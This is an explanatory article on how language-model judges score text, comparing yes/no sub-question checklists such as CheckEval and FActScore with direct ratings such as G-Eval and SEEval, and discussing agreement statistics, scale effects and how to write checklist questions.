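# Chain-of-thought prompting as a scoring procedure: from yes/no sub-questions to a number

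## What it means to score text by asking questions about it

Sub-question scoring is a way to grade text with a language model. Someone splits the judgement into yes/no questions, the model answers each question about the text, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. The usual alternative is direct rating, in which the model reads the text and gives a number on a scale, such as 4 out of 5. Both methods are used for summaries, chat replies, essays and other writing that has no single correct version, where human grading is slow and expensive. The grading model is called the judge, and the text it grades, usually written by another model, is called the output.

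*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of scoring a reply for naturalness. Two people are chatting about concerts, and one mentions a Foo Fighters show so loud that it registered on New Zealand's seismic monitors. A dialogue model replies that it thinks it has heard that before and thinks it was really cool. A judge then answers eight yes/no questions about the reply. It answers yes to seven: the reply doesn't repeat itself, its message is clear, each sentence has a clear meaning, the tone is consistent, and there is no jargon, major grammatical error or ambiguous wording. It answers no to whether each sentence relates directly to the topic. The score is the fraction of yes answers, 7/8 or 0.875, which rounds to 0.88.

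People gave the same reply 3 on a scale of 1 to 3, and a direct rating gave it 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest possible mark and dividing by the range of the scale puts both marks on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mark becomes 1.0 and the direct rating becomes (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. So the score from the checklist (the set of sub-questions) is much closer to the human mark than the direct rating is.

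Lee and colleagues chose this single example, so it can't show which method is better. It is also a bit weaker than it looks, because elsewhere in the paper they rate naturalness directly on a scale of 1 to 3, where a 2 would become 0.5, and their full naturalness checklist has 28 questions rather than eight. The one no is debatable too, since the reply plainly refers to the concert under discussion. But because the 0.88 is calculated from eight separate answers, a reader who disagrees with that no can change it to a yes and correct the score to 1.0, whereas a direct rating of 2 has no individual answers to correct.

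### Three procedures with one name

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The term covers at least three ways of scoring text that differ in where the score comes from.

In the simplest version, the judge reasons for a while and then states a rating. For example, in SEEval, one of the methods Lee and colleagues compare with their own, the judge writes a brief justification and then its rating.

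The intermediate text can also be a plan. A model turns the grading criteria into a list of evaluation steps. The judge then receives a prompt containing that list and the output, and states a rating. G-Eval, the direct-rating method behind the 0.25 above, works this way. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) uses G-Eval to rate dialogue replies from 1 to 5 for informativeness, coherence and humanness.

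Then there is sub-question scoring proper. The judge gives a verdict on each sub-question and never states a score at all. An aggregation rule, meaning the formula that turns verdicts into a score, does the rest. If v₁ to vₙ are the verdicts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the simplest rule is the share of yeses:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Only question-based scoring computes the number outside the model, by applying an aggregation rule to the model's yes/no verdicts. A judge that reasons first can list four faults and still give a 5, as can a judge with a list of steps in its prompt, because the reasoning and the steps inform the score without determining it. With an aggregation rule, anyone who has the verdicts can recompute the same score. If the score is the mean of eight verdicts, flipping one changes it by exactly 0.125.

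Breaking the judgment into yes/no questions does not make the score correct. A model still answers the questions, and someone still has to choose them and the formula that combines the answers. Only the final calculation happens outside the model. If the model misreads the text, it will repeat the mistake across all eight answers, and the formula will average those errors into the score.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a recent survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), makes a similar but slightly different distinction. It sorts rubrics (written grading criteria of any form) by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a proposition that is either true of the output or not. The survey classes G-Eval as analytic. Atomic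 rubrics suit sub-question scoring, but a judge can also use them without scoring that way. A judge who read 28 atomic criteria and then chose an overall number from a general impression would still be rating the text directly.

### Where the procedure comes from

People scored text with many small checks before language models could do the checking. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, people broke several human-written summaries of the same material into short units of content and weighted each unit by how many of the summaries contained it. They then looked for those units in the summary being tested. The score came from the weights of the units they found, so nobody had to rate the summary as a whole on a scale of 1 to 5.

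Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, used models to do the checking. They criticized the standard automatic measures, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words the same. In their method, QAGS, one model writes questions from the summary, aimed at the names and noun phrases in it. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. The word overlap between the two answers gives a score for each question, and the summary's score is the average over all the questions, normally 20.

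Wang and colleagues illustrate QAGS with a summary of a rugby report. The summary says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season, but the article credits Joel Moon. The summary also says Ryan Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time, and the question about this can't be answered from the article. Both mention an unbeaten run of six matches. On these three questions alone, the summary would score one third. Wang and colleagues also point out that QAGS can't detect a failure to summarize, because a "summary" that copies the entire article is perfectly consistent with it.

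QAGS uses open questions (who, how many), so its formula has to compare phrases. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), a language model writes yes/no questions instead, and the score is the share of questions that get the same answer from the summary and the source. *LongSumEval* (2026) applies question-answering checks to summaries of long documents.

All of that concerns facts. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, carried yes/no questions over to vaguer qualities such as coherence and fluency. Their evaluator, UniEval, gets one question per quality, for example whether this is a coherent summary of the document. The score comes from how strongly the model leans towards each answer:

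score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model puts probability 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no", the score is 0.75. Zhong and colleagues trained the model on good texts and on copies they had damaged. To make a copy incoherent, they swapped in a sentence from a different summary, and to make one disfluent, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words. UniEval doesn't fit neatly into the three-way distinction. A formula outside the model computes the score, but it uses the answer to only one broad question, so there are no parts to inspect. Zhong and colleagues say nobody can tell how the model arrives at its scores, which they list as a limitation.

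The current method of scoring a text by its share of yes answers is closest to the one Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) use in *FActScore*. They break a long text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, which they liken to the content units of the Pyramid method. A text's FActScore is the share of its facts that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it did not decline to answer. They score facts rather than sentences because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did. In their illustration, two biographies would both get zero under a rule that every statement must hold, but FActScore gives one 66.7% and the other 10.0%.

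Min and colleagues state what they have to assume for this to make sense:

- whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate;
- every fact matters equally;
- the source does not contradict or repeat itself.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all of these. The equal weights differ from the Pyramid method, which gave more weight to a unit that many people had included. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by refusing hard prompts, and ChatGPT declined about 14% of the prompts.

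CheckEval, the source of the concert example, takes the qualities that UniEval covers with one question each and splits them into many small questions, as FActScore splits a text into many small facts. It also keeps the equal weights, which are harder to defend here because "is the tone consistent?" and "are there no major grammatical errors?" may not matter equally to a reader. The first assumption, that the answer is beyond debate, fits a date of birth much better than the tone of a reply.

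### Correlation and agreement

Researchers test a scoring method by comparing its scores with people's (human agreement) and by comparing different judges' scores on the same material (inter-judge agreement). Lee and colleagues report human agreement as a correlation and inter-judge agreement as a coefficient that corrects for chance. These are different kinds of quantity and are easy to confuse.

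Pearson correlation, r, measures how close two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. If people give four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, r is about 0.90, because the last score is above the line through the first three. Spearman's ρ applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores, so here it is 1.0, since the order is identical. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both sides put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the judge swaps the middle two of four summaries, five of the six pairs keep their order and τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, while ρ is 0.8. A τ from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a ρ from another. For example, the same UniEval scores on one set of summaries have an average correlation with human scores of 0.474 by Spearman and 0.377 by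 Kendall.

The correlation also depends on whether the researcher compares individual replies or whole systems. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, built an automatic measure for dialogue whose Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.42 across individual replies and 1.0 across systems, after averaging the scores of each system's replies. Ranking a handful of systems correctly is much easier than grading a single reply.

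Correlation is blind to a constant offset. A judge that always marks one point below people correlates with them perfectly and never once agrees with them. For verdicts, the obvious thing to count is the share of questions on which two judges give the same answer. This raw agreement misleads when most answers are yes. Suppose two judges answer the same 100 questions:

| | Balanced answers | Mostly yes |
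|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 0 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Each judge's yeses | 50 | 95 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each judge says no five times, but never to the same question. They agree 90% of the time despite having no shared idea of what deserves a no. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if they answered at random but kept their rates of yes and no. Here chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the judges agree slightly less often than expected by chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two judges.

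Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If judges differ on 10% of comparisons where chance would make them differ on 50%, alpha is 0.8. It works with any number of judges and with missing answers, and on an ordered scale it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Mehri and Eskenazi also wanted to account for the size of disagreements, so they reported correlations between annotators instead of Cohen's kappa.

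Correcting for chance agreement can change how a published figure reads. Min and colleagues report that two annotators gave facts the same label 96% of the time for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for the search-based PerplexityAI, without correcting for chance. A rough correction, which assumes that both annotators used each label at its overall rate, gives kappas of about 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. PerplexityAI's facts were mostly supported, so annotators would agree on them more often by chance.

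Kappa, however, is also unreliable when answers are lopsided. When nearly every answer is yes, a few stray disagreements can bring it close to zero even if the judges are careful. Lee and colleagues therefore dropped it when they had people check the quality of their checklist questions, and reported exact-match rates of 0.677 and 0.634 on their two sets of questions. But exact match can be high by chance. Three annotators who each said yes to a random nine items in ten would all agree 73% of the time, so rates like these are weak evidence that the annotators shared a standard. It is safest to check the share of yeses alongside whichever coefficient a paper reports.

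### The test data

Three collections of human judgements recur in this research. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) contains ratings from 1 to 5 of the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. For the Topical-Chat ratings, Mehri and Eskenazi had three people rate each of 360 replies in 60 conversations for naturalness, interest and other qualities. QAGS is also the name of a test set of 474 news summaries, for which Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether each sentence was factually consistent with the article.

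Lopsided answers can reflect the texts being scored. In SummEval, 14 of the 17 systems in the table of human ratings average above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, so almost all answers to a checklist on factual consistency should be yes.

The human marks are not fully reliable either. SummEval's three experts reached an alpha of only 0.41 in their first round. It rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their larger disagreements with one another's scores visible. Fabbri and colleagues also hired crowd workers to rate the same summaries, and the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. On Topical-Chat, pairs of annotators had an average Spearman correlation of 0.49 on naturalness, the quality in the concert example. A judge whose correlation with such marks is well below 1.0 may be failing, or it may be about as good as another person.

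Yes/no questions do not remove the problem. The QAGS annotators made a binary choice about each sentence, and their alpha was 0.51 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.34 on the more loosely worded XSUM summaries. The QAGS method also did worse on XSUM, where its Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.17, compared with 0.55 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Increasing the number of questions from five to fifty raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.58 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, but only from 0.16 to 0.18 on XSUM.

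## Asking for the number directly: zero-shot, few-shot and reasoned ratings

A direct rating takes one prompt, which at minimum contains the task, the output and a request for a number. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) used such a prompt in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. It tells the judge to evaluate the quality of an AI assistant's response and return a score between 1 (bad) and 5 (very good), without defining quality. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt has no graded examples, though it can still contain detailed criteria. For example, the zero-shot essay prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) includes the question and a holistic rubric for a scale of 0 to 4.

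Murugadoss and colleagues tested how much the criteria matter by comparing the bare prompt with one that names the quality to judge, such as "logicality", and one that also defines the quality and describes each score. For logicality, a story gets a 1 if it is full of absurd things and a 4 if it largely makes sense apart from one or two things. Across 34 qualities from eight sets of human judgements, GPT-4 Turbo's average Pearson correlation with people was 0.414 with the bare prompt, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Naming the quality helped, but adding the definition and score descriptions made almost no difference.

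The rubric helped some smaller models more. Llama 3 8B rose from 0.294 with the name alone to 0.352 with the rubric, although Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. Averaged over the judges, the rubric raised the correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of stories but left it at 0.426 on the Topical-Chat dialogues. Perhaps the models had already learned roughly what people mean by a natural or coherent reply, but not what a particular group of annotators meant by a logical story.

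Murugadoss and colleagues also scored each output without a prompt, using its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model. For Mistral, a small open model, perplexity correlated with the human marks at 0.324, while the model's best ratings reached 0.311. This suggests that a direct rating may partly measure how closely the output resembles text the model would have written anyway, whatever criteria are in the prompt.

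### Graded examples and anchoring

Few-shot rating adds a few example outputs to the prompt, with the marks people gave them. The examples can show the judge how strict to be, which is hard to put into a rubric. They can also anchor the judge, pulling its marks towards whatever pattern the examples have.

Both effects show up in an early experiment. In *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring*, Lee, Latif and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade 1,650 answers by American middle-school pupils to six science tasks. In one task, pupils explain what happens when vapour from a hot shower meets a cold mirror. The rubric has two components: the gas turns into a liquid, and it does so because the particles slow down. An answer with both is graded Proficient, one with only one is Developing, and one with neither is Beginning. The table gives the average share of answers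 on which GPT-4 matched the human grade.

| Prompt | No examples | Four graded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| With chain of thought | 0.553 | 0.652 |
| With chain of thought, question and rubric | 0.683 | 0.698 |

The examples added 11 percentage points without the rubric and only 1.4 with it, so the examples and rubric seem to supply much the same information. Lee, Latif and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when combined with the question and rubric. But they never tested the question and rubric without reasoning, so those might account for the whole gain. In the other two rows, GPT-4 was grading answers to a question it hadn't seen. The basic prompt already asked for a short explanation before the grade, so adding "Let's think step by step" changed very little. Only the few-shot prompts really compare reasoning with no reasoning, because there GPT-4 copied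 the grade-only format of the examples and dropped its explanations. Reasoning made almost no difference there (0.652 against 0.660).

The accuracies for each level show the anchoring. On the three two-level tasks, half the answers belonged in each level. GPT-4 put an average of 71% of them in the upper level without examples and 42% with four examples. The size of this shift is more certain than its direction, because the paper may have swapped the labels for the two levels. Its figures for two of the three-level tasks add up only if the top and bottom labels are swapped. On one three-level task, GPT-4 recognized 96 of the 120 Developing answers with the basic prompt, but only 3 after seeing four examples with written-out reasoning.

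Examples can also disagree with the rubric. In one example for the mirror task, a pupil wrote that the molecules were getting warmer and moving faster as they turned into a gas. This reverses both components of the rubric, yet the human grade was Developing, not Beginning. A judge given both the rubric and this example gets conflicting guidance on how to grade such an answer.

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. With five graded examples, the judge did worse than with none on three of five sub-scores, better on one and no differently on the other. Adding written reasoning to the examples improved its performance on four of the five.

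The mirror rubric is nearly a checklist with an aggregation rule, in which the number of components determines the grade. But the model applied the rule itself, so it could make errors that a formula outside the model would have prevented. Another task had only one component, that water particles move faster when the water is heated. GPT-3.5 marked that component as present in a pupil's answer but still graded the answer Beginning.

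### How G-Eval computes a rating

The best-known version of direct rating comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. To rate the coherence of a news summary, it goes like this:

1. A person writes the task and the criterion. Here the criterion is a scale of 1 to 5 with a definition: a coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and isn't just a heap of related information.
2. The model writes its own evaluation steps. The prompt ends with the words "Evaluation Steps:" and the model continues from there. For coherence it produced three steps: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.
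3. The judge receives the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the coherence score. It fills in a number and nothing else.
4. A formula combines the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible number.

Liu and colleagues added the formula because the plain number had two faults. One value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, often dominated. The judges also answered in whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, so many outputs tied. If p(s) is the probability of the score s, then

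score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30 to the values 2 to 5. The weighted score is 0.10 + 0.45 + 2.00 + 1.50 = 4.05, while the most likely single value is 4. For a weaker summary, the probabilities might be 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.05. The most likely value is still 4, but the weighted score is 3.45, so the formula separates two summaries that would otherwise tie.

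As with UniEval, a formula outside the model computes the final score, but it only averages the judge's candidate ratings, so nobody can trace the 4.05 to a particular flaw in the summary.

GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings per output and used the frequencies instead. One 2, three 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would give the 4.05 above. With these probabilities, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.18, so a second run could easily give 3.9 or 4.2, and a gap of 0.1 between two summaries would be weak evidence that one is better.

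On SummEval, the weighting raised GPT-3.5's Spearman correlation with human ratings by between 0.025 and 0.085, depending on the quality being rated. GPT-4 gained at most 0.036, and its Kendall's τ fell, from 0.472 to 0.457 on coherence. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, which their calculation counts neither for nor against a judge, so a judge that ties many pairs isn't penalized for them. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same formula to rate how harmful a model's answers are on a scale of 0 to 100. A judge that puts 60% probability on 30 and 40% on 40 gives a score of 34.

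### Whether steps and explanations help

The steps the model writes for itself add little. In Liu and colleagues' test on SummEval, the steps raised GPT-4's Spearman correlations by 0.009 to 0.023. Chiang and Lee (2023) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The steps raised the Pearson correlation for three of SummEval's qualities (coherence went from 0.344 to 0.450) and lowered it for fluency, from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference to three qualities and worsened results on the fourth, groundedness (whether a reply draws on the facts supplied).

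Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion. The three coherence steps are an example, since the last one amounts to "give a score". The steps can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. In G-Eval's prompt for engaging dialogue, the last step is for the judge to explain its rating, but the form right below it allows only scores.

Chiang and Lee then changed how the prompt requests the rating. They tried G-Eval's "score only" form, an open question (how coherent is the summary, on a scale of 1 to 5?), a rating followed by an explanation, and an analysis followed by a rating. Here are some of the Pearson correlations with human marks, all without G-Eval's steps:

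| Requested answer | Coherence (SummEval) | Relevance (SummEval) | Naturalness (Topical-Chat) | Groundedness (Topical-Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.358 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.464 | 0.563 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.580 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.635 | 0.444 | 0.573 | 0.725 |

The improvement in the third row is strange, because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the rating can't have influenced it. The open question also beat "score only" on nearly every quality, even though it too mostly produced a bare number. So a good part of the apparent benefit of reasoning must come from the wording of the request. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that has to explain itself chooses ratings that are easier to explain, and that these tend to be closer to people's ratings.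 That may be right, but they didn't test it.

These results come from one 2023 model. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) moves the explanation earlier, before the judge sees any output. The judge gets the G-Eval prompt and a request, taken from research on how students learn, to explain what the task means to it, what is new in it, and how it relates to what it already knows. The judge writes one explanation for each quality, and the same text then goes into the prompt for every output. Wu and colleagues expect the explanation to help by recasting the task in familiar terms and, as sub-questions do, by breaking a vague quality into smaller, more objective parts.

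With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the average Spearman correlations were:

| Method | Topical-Chat, one rating | Topical-Chat, 20 ratings | SummEval, one rating | SummEval, 20 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.484 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.530 |
| SEEval | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.528 |

SEEval is a little ahead when each method gives one rating per output, and level with Chiang and Lee's method when both average 20. A single SEEval rating also did about as well as 20 ratings from the other methods. That result is more useful than Wu and colleagues' claim that SEEval is 20 times more efficient, which compares the time for one SEEval rating with the time for 20 from the others. With one rating each, all three methods took about the same time.

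### Reasoning and the spread of scores

Many newer models have a built-in mode for reasoning at length before answering. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judges with and without it. The judges without it performed worse, even with graded examples, rubrics or reference answers. On a multilingual test, reasoning judges scored 84.45 and the others 75.57, but that test has judges pick the better of two replies, which is a different skill from rating one reply on a scale.

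*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures whether judges are consistent with themselves. Without reasoning, consistency fell for many models on easy comparisons. On hard comparisons, the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed about the same or improved. A judge can be consistently wrong, so self-consistency is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

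*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) is the most directly relevant to G-Eval's formula, which uses the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. But when judges used the mean to score outputs or compare pairs, they did better without chain-of-thought prompting in 30 of 40 cases.

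That pattern would make sense if reasoning narrows the spread of possible scores. If the judge first writes that a summary has one minor flaw and therefore deserves a 4, it will put nearly all its probability on 4, and the weighted mean will be about 4.0, the same as the most likely score. The judge might still notice a second flaw on another run and argue for a 3, but a single run no longer shows that uncertainty. Recovering the fine-grained score requires sampling several arguments and averaging their ratings. The SEEval comparison partly fits this account. Averaging 20 ratings raised the analyse-first method from 0.496 to 0.530 on SummEval, but it did nothing for G-Eval, which rates without writing an argument first and should benefit from averaging at least as much. So whether a judge should reason first probably depends on how its score is computed. Reasoning can do less harm when the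 judge gives a single rating than when its probabilities are used to compute a weighted mean.

### The same text on a different scale

All these methods need a scale, and the choice is usually arbitrary. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, measured how much that choice matters. Five recent models, all at their lowest reasoning settings, rated news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. For each task, only the scale in the prompt changed, and it took 16 forms. It had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and was centred on zero (such as −2 to +2) or had no negative values (such as 1 to 5).

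Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in one respect. A single change to the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average, and it moved about 20% of texts into a different category when they divided the range into equal thirds. Some movement is inevitable because a three-point scale rounds every score to 0, 0.5 or 1. On a 21-point scale, rounding can shift a score by at most 0.025, but switching between decimals and whole numbers still moved scores by 0.078. Part of that shift may be random, since the three open models ran at settings that can produce different scores for the same prompt.

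Toxicity ratings were by far the worst affected, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. When decimals were allowed, judges put 47% to 52% of comments in the most toxic third on scales centred on zero, but only 12% to 22% on scales without negative values. The judges probably used 0 for "not toxic", even though they were instructed to give harmless comments the lowest score. On a scale from −1 to +1, a harmless comment rated 0 lands in the middle of the range, and a mildly rude one rated +0.4 converts to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale, which counts as extremely toxic.

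More detailed instructions hardly changed the sensitivity to the scale. In a second version of the prompt, the judge scored several dimensions of each text, such as insults, threats and profanity, before giving the final score. This was still direct rating, because the prompt specified that the final score was not an average of the dimension scores. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning level reduced the average shift by only 0.006 to 0.016, and one model, Qwen3.8 27B, changed more categories at the highest level than at the lowest when the number of points on the scale changed.

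The choice of scale may not matter much if a study only ranks texts. For sentiment, the rank correlation with human labels was between 0.87 and 0.95 on every scale. The choice matters most when someone applies a cut-off, such as removing every comment above 0.67, or compares toxicity rates from two studies that used different scales.

### Three faults in the numbers

Jo and colleagues found that scores still bunch at midpoints and whole numbers, even on scales that allow decimals. When rating political leaning, the judges put between 44% and 67% of sentences in the middle third of the scale, while the human labels put 19% there. Those labels describe the news outlet rather than the sentence, so the judges may well be right that many sentences are neutral. Bunching makes it hard to tell good outputs apart. It can also hide a judge's errors, because a judge that gives nearly everything a 3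 will often be within a point of the human score even if its scores barely depend on the text. G-Eval's weighting spreads the scores out, but it can only use differences that are already in the judge's probabilities.

The steps between neighbouring values are also unclear. For logicality, a 4 is "largely makes sense, except one or two things" and a 3 is "roughly makes sense", and a reader could defend either for the same story. Averaging arguably makes this worse because it treats the steps from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 as equal. If a 5 means flawless and a 4 means one slip, while 2 and 3 both mean badly flawed, a mean of 4.05 has no clear meaning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that direct scoring relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, whereas comparing two outputs gives the judge a concrete reference. Direct ratings can still match comparisons closely.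 On one dataset in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), a model's direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with a ranking built from people's pairwise choices, while experts' direct scores reached 0.85.

Judges also use the same scale differently. A strict judge's 3 can be a lenient judge's 4, which matters if the pass mark is 4. Lee and colleagues, who designed CheckEval, found low agreement and high variance between judges that gave direct ratings, which they attribute to combining subjective criteria with numerical scales. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude scored school science materials more strictly than GPT-4o and Gemini, which were more likely to give partial credit. Human reviewers accepted Claude's reasoning and suggestions more readily than its scores. For the earth science materials, reviewers agreed with about 86% of the models' reasoning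 but only about 65% of their scores.

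## Writing the sub-questions

Much of the judgement in sub-question scoring goes into writing the questions. Whoever writes the checklist decides which faults to include, how many times each one counts, and which faults to leave out.

Suppose someone asks a model for a notice telling residents that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday. The notice must be under 60 words, apologize, and give a phone number for questions. That makes four requirements, so the checklist has four questions:

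1. Does the notice say that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday?
2. Is the notice under 60 words?
3. Does the notice apologize?
4. Does the notice give a phone number for questions?

If the score is the share of yeses, a notice that gets everything right but runs to 90 words scores 3/4. Here are four ways to spoil the list:

| Fault | Example | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound question | "Does the notice apologize and give a phone number?" replaces questions 3 and 4 | A notice with an apology but no number scores 2/3, and so does a notice with neither | Ask about each separately |
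| Overlapping pair | "Is the notice brief?" joins question 2 | The 90-word notice fails twice and drops from 0.75 to 0.60 | Delete the vaguer question |
| A yes that is bad news | "Is the notice longer than 60 words?" replaces question 2 | A perfect notice scores 0.75 and the 90-word notice scores 1.0 | Reverse the question |
| Missing requirement | No question covers the phone number | A notice without a number scores 1.0 instead of 0.75 | Check the list against the instruction, phrase by phrase |

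*From Structure to Validity* (2026) turns rules like these into a prompt that has a model grade each proposed criterion from 0 to 1. The criterion should be concrete, specific to the task, and answerable with yes or no from the response. Different judges should read it the same way, and it should separate better responses from worse ones. It should also be atomic, meaning it contains exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. Question 1 arguably breaks the last rule, because a notice could announce the closure but name the wrong day.

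The methods differ mainly in the source of their questions, which can be a general quality, the instruction, a reference answer, the output itself or a set of sample outputs. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that reimplements ten published checklist pipelines, also separates methods that write a new list for every input from those that write one list for a whole collection.

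### From a general quality

CheckEval writes one list for each quality and uses it for every output. For the coherence of news summaries, it works like this:

1. People divide coherence into sub-dimensions, namely staying on topic, logical flow and a consistent point of view.
2. People write a seed question for each sub-dimension, such as whether the summary presents its information in a logical order.
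3. GPT-4o adds 7 questions that approach the sub-dimensions from other angles (diversification) and 13 that break the seeds into narrower questions (elaboration).
4. GPT-4o filters the list. It looks for questions that repeat one another, belong to a different quality or fuss over minor points. For coherence it removed none, so the final list has 3 + 7 + 13 = 23 questions.

Lee and colleagues left the first step to people because models often confused the qualities, for example coherence with fluency. They also kept the seeds fairly broad because very narrow seeds led models to write questions that strayed from the original intent.

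Elaboration produces overlapping questions by design. In Lee and colleagues' example, the seed "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" leads to a narrower question about whether proper nouns are spelled correctly. The seed stays in the list, so one misspelled name gets two "no" answers. Their example of diversification turns the spelling question into "Are all sentences complete, with no fragments or missing components?", which repeats another fluency seed word for word.

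The filter should catch such repeats, but it removed only 10 of the 228 questions in the eight lists for SummEval and Topical-Chat. Three people with doctoral-level training then checked the questions. After augmentation (diversification and elaboration together), they approved 93% of the SummEval questions and 96% of the Topical-Chat questions. After filtering, they applied the filter's own criteria and approved 81% and 85%. They typically wanted one or two more questions removed from each list, mostly because of overlap. Removing these by hand did not change Mistral-Large's average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval (0.549) and lowered it from 0.645 to 0.644 on Topical-Chat.

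Dropping whole steps also made little difference. Without the filter, the average correlation stayed at 0.48 on SummEval and fell from 0.55 to 0.54 on Topical-Chat, which is unsurprising because the filter removes so few questions. Without augmentation, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.53. If that version used only the seed questions, it had 15 questions for SummEval's four qualities instead of 113, so the extra questions improved the correlation by only 0.02. Someone on a tight budget could reasonably use only the seeds.

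It may matter more that none of the five groundedness seeds for Topical-Chat mentions the facts a reply should draw on. Two of them are nearly the same question, whether the reply is consistent with earlier utterances and whether it avoids contradicting earlier information. The 21 questions that GPT-4o added may have filled the gap. Still, CheckEval is weak on groundedness, where six of the twelve judges matched people better when they used G-Eval's direct rating.

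AutoChecklist includes two other ways to build a shared list. One merges reviewers' comments into general questions. The other, InteractEval, draws its questions from think-aloud comments by people and models as they evaluate texts. On 100 SummEval summaries, Zhou and Tan found that InteractEval had a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings than their version of CheckEval on coherence (0.76 against 0.69), consistency (0.84 against 0.71) and relevance (0.61 against 0.54), but a lower one on fluency (0.71 against 0.81). With only 100 summaries, the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

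### From the instruction

A general list of questions about coherence or fluency would not reveal that the lift notice has no phone number. InFoBench, a 2024 test of how well models follow instructions, bases its questions on the instruction instead. According to *Prosa* (2026), InFoBench breaks each instruction into pass/fail requirements and scores the share that the output meets. TICK, also from 2024, uses a single prompt to have a model write yes/no questions from the instruction, without a reference answer. The checklist for the lift notice is this kind of list.

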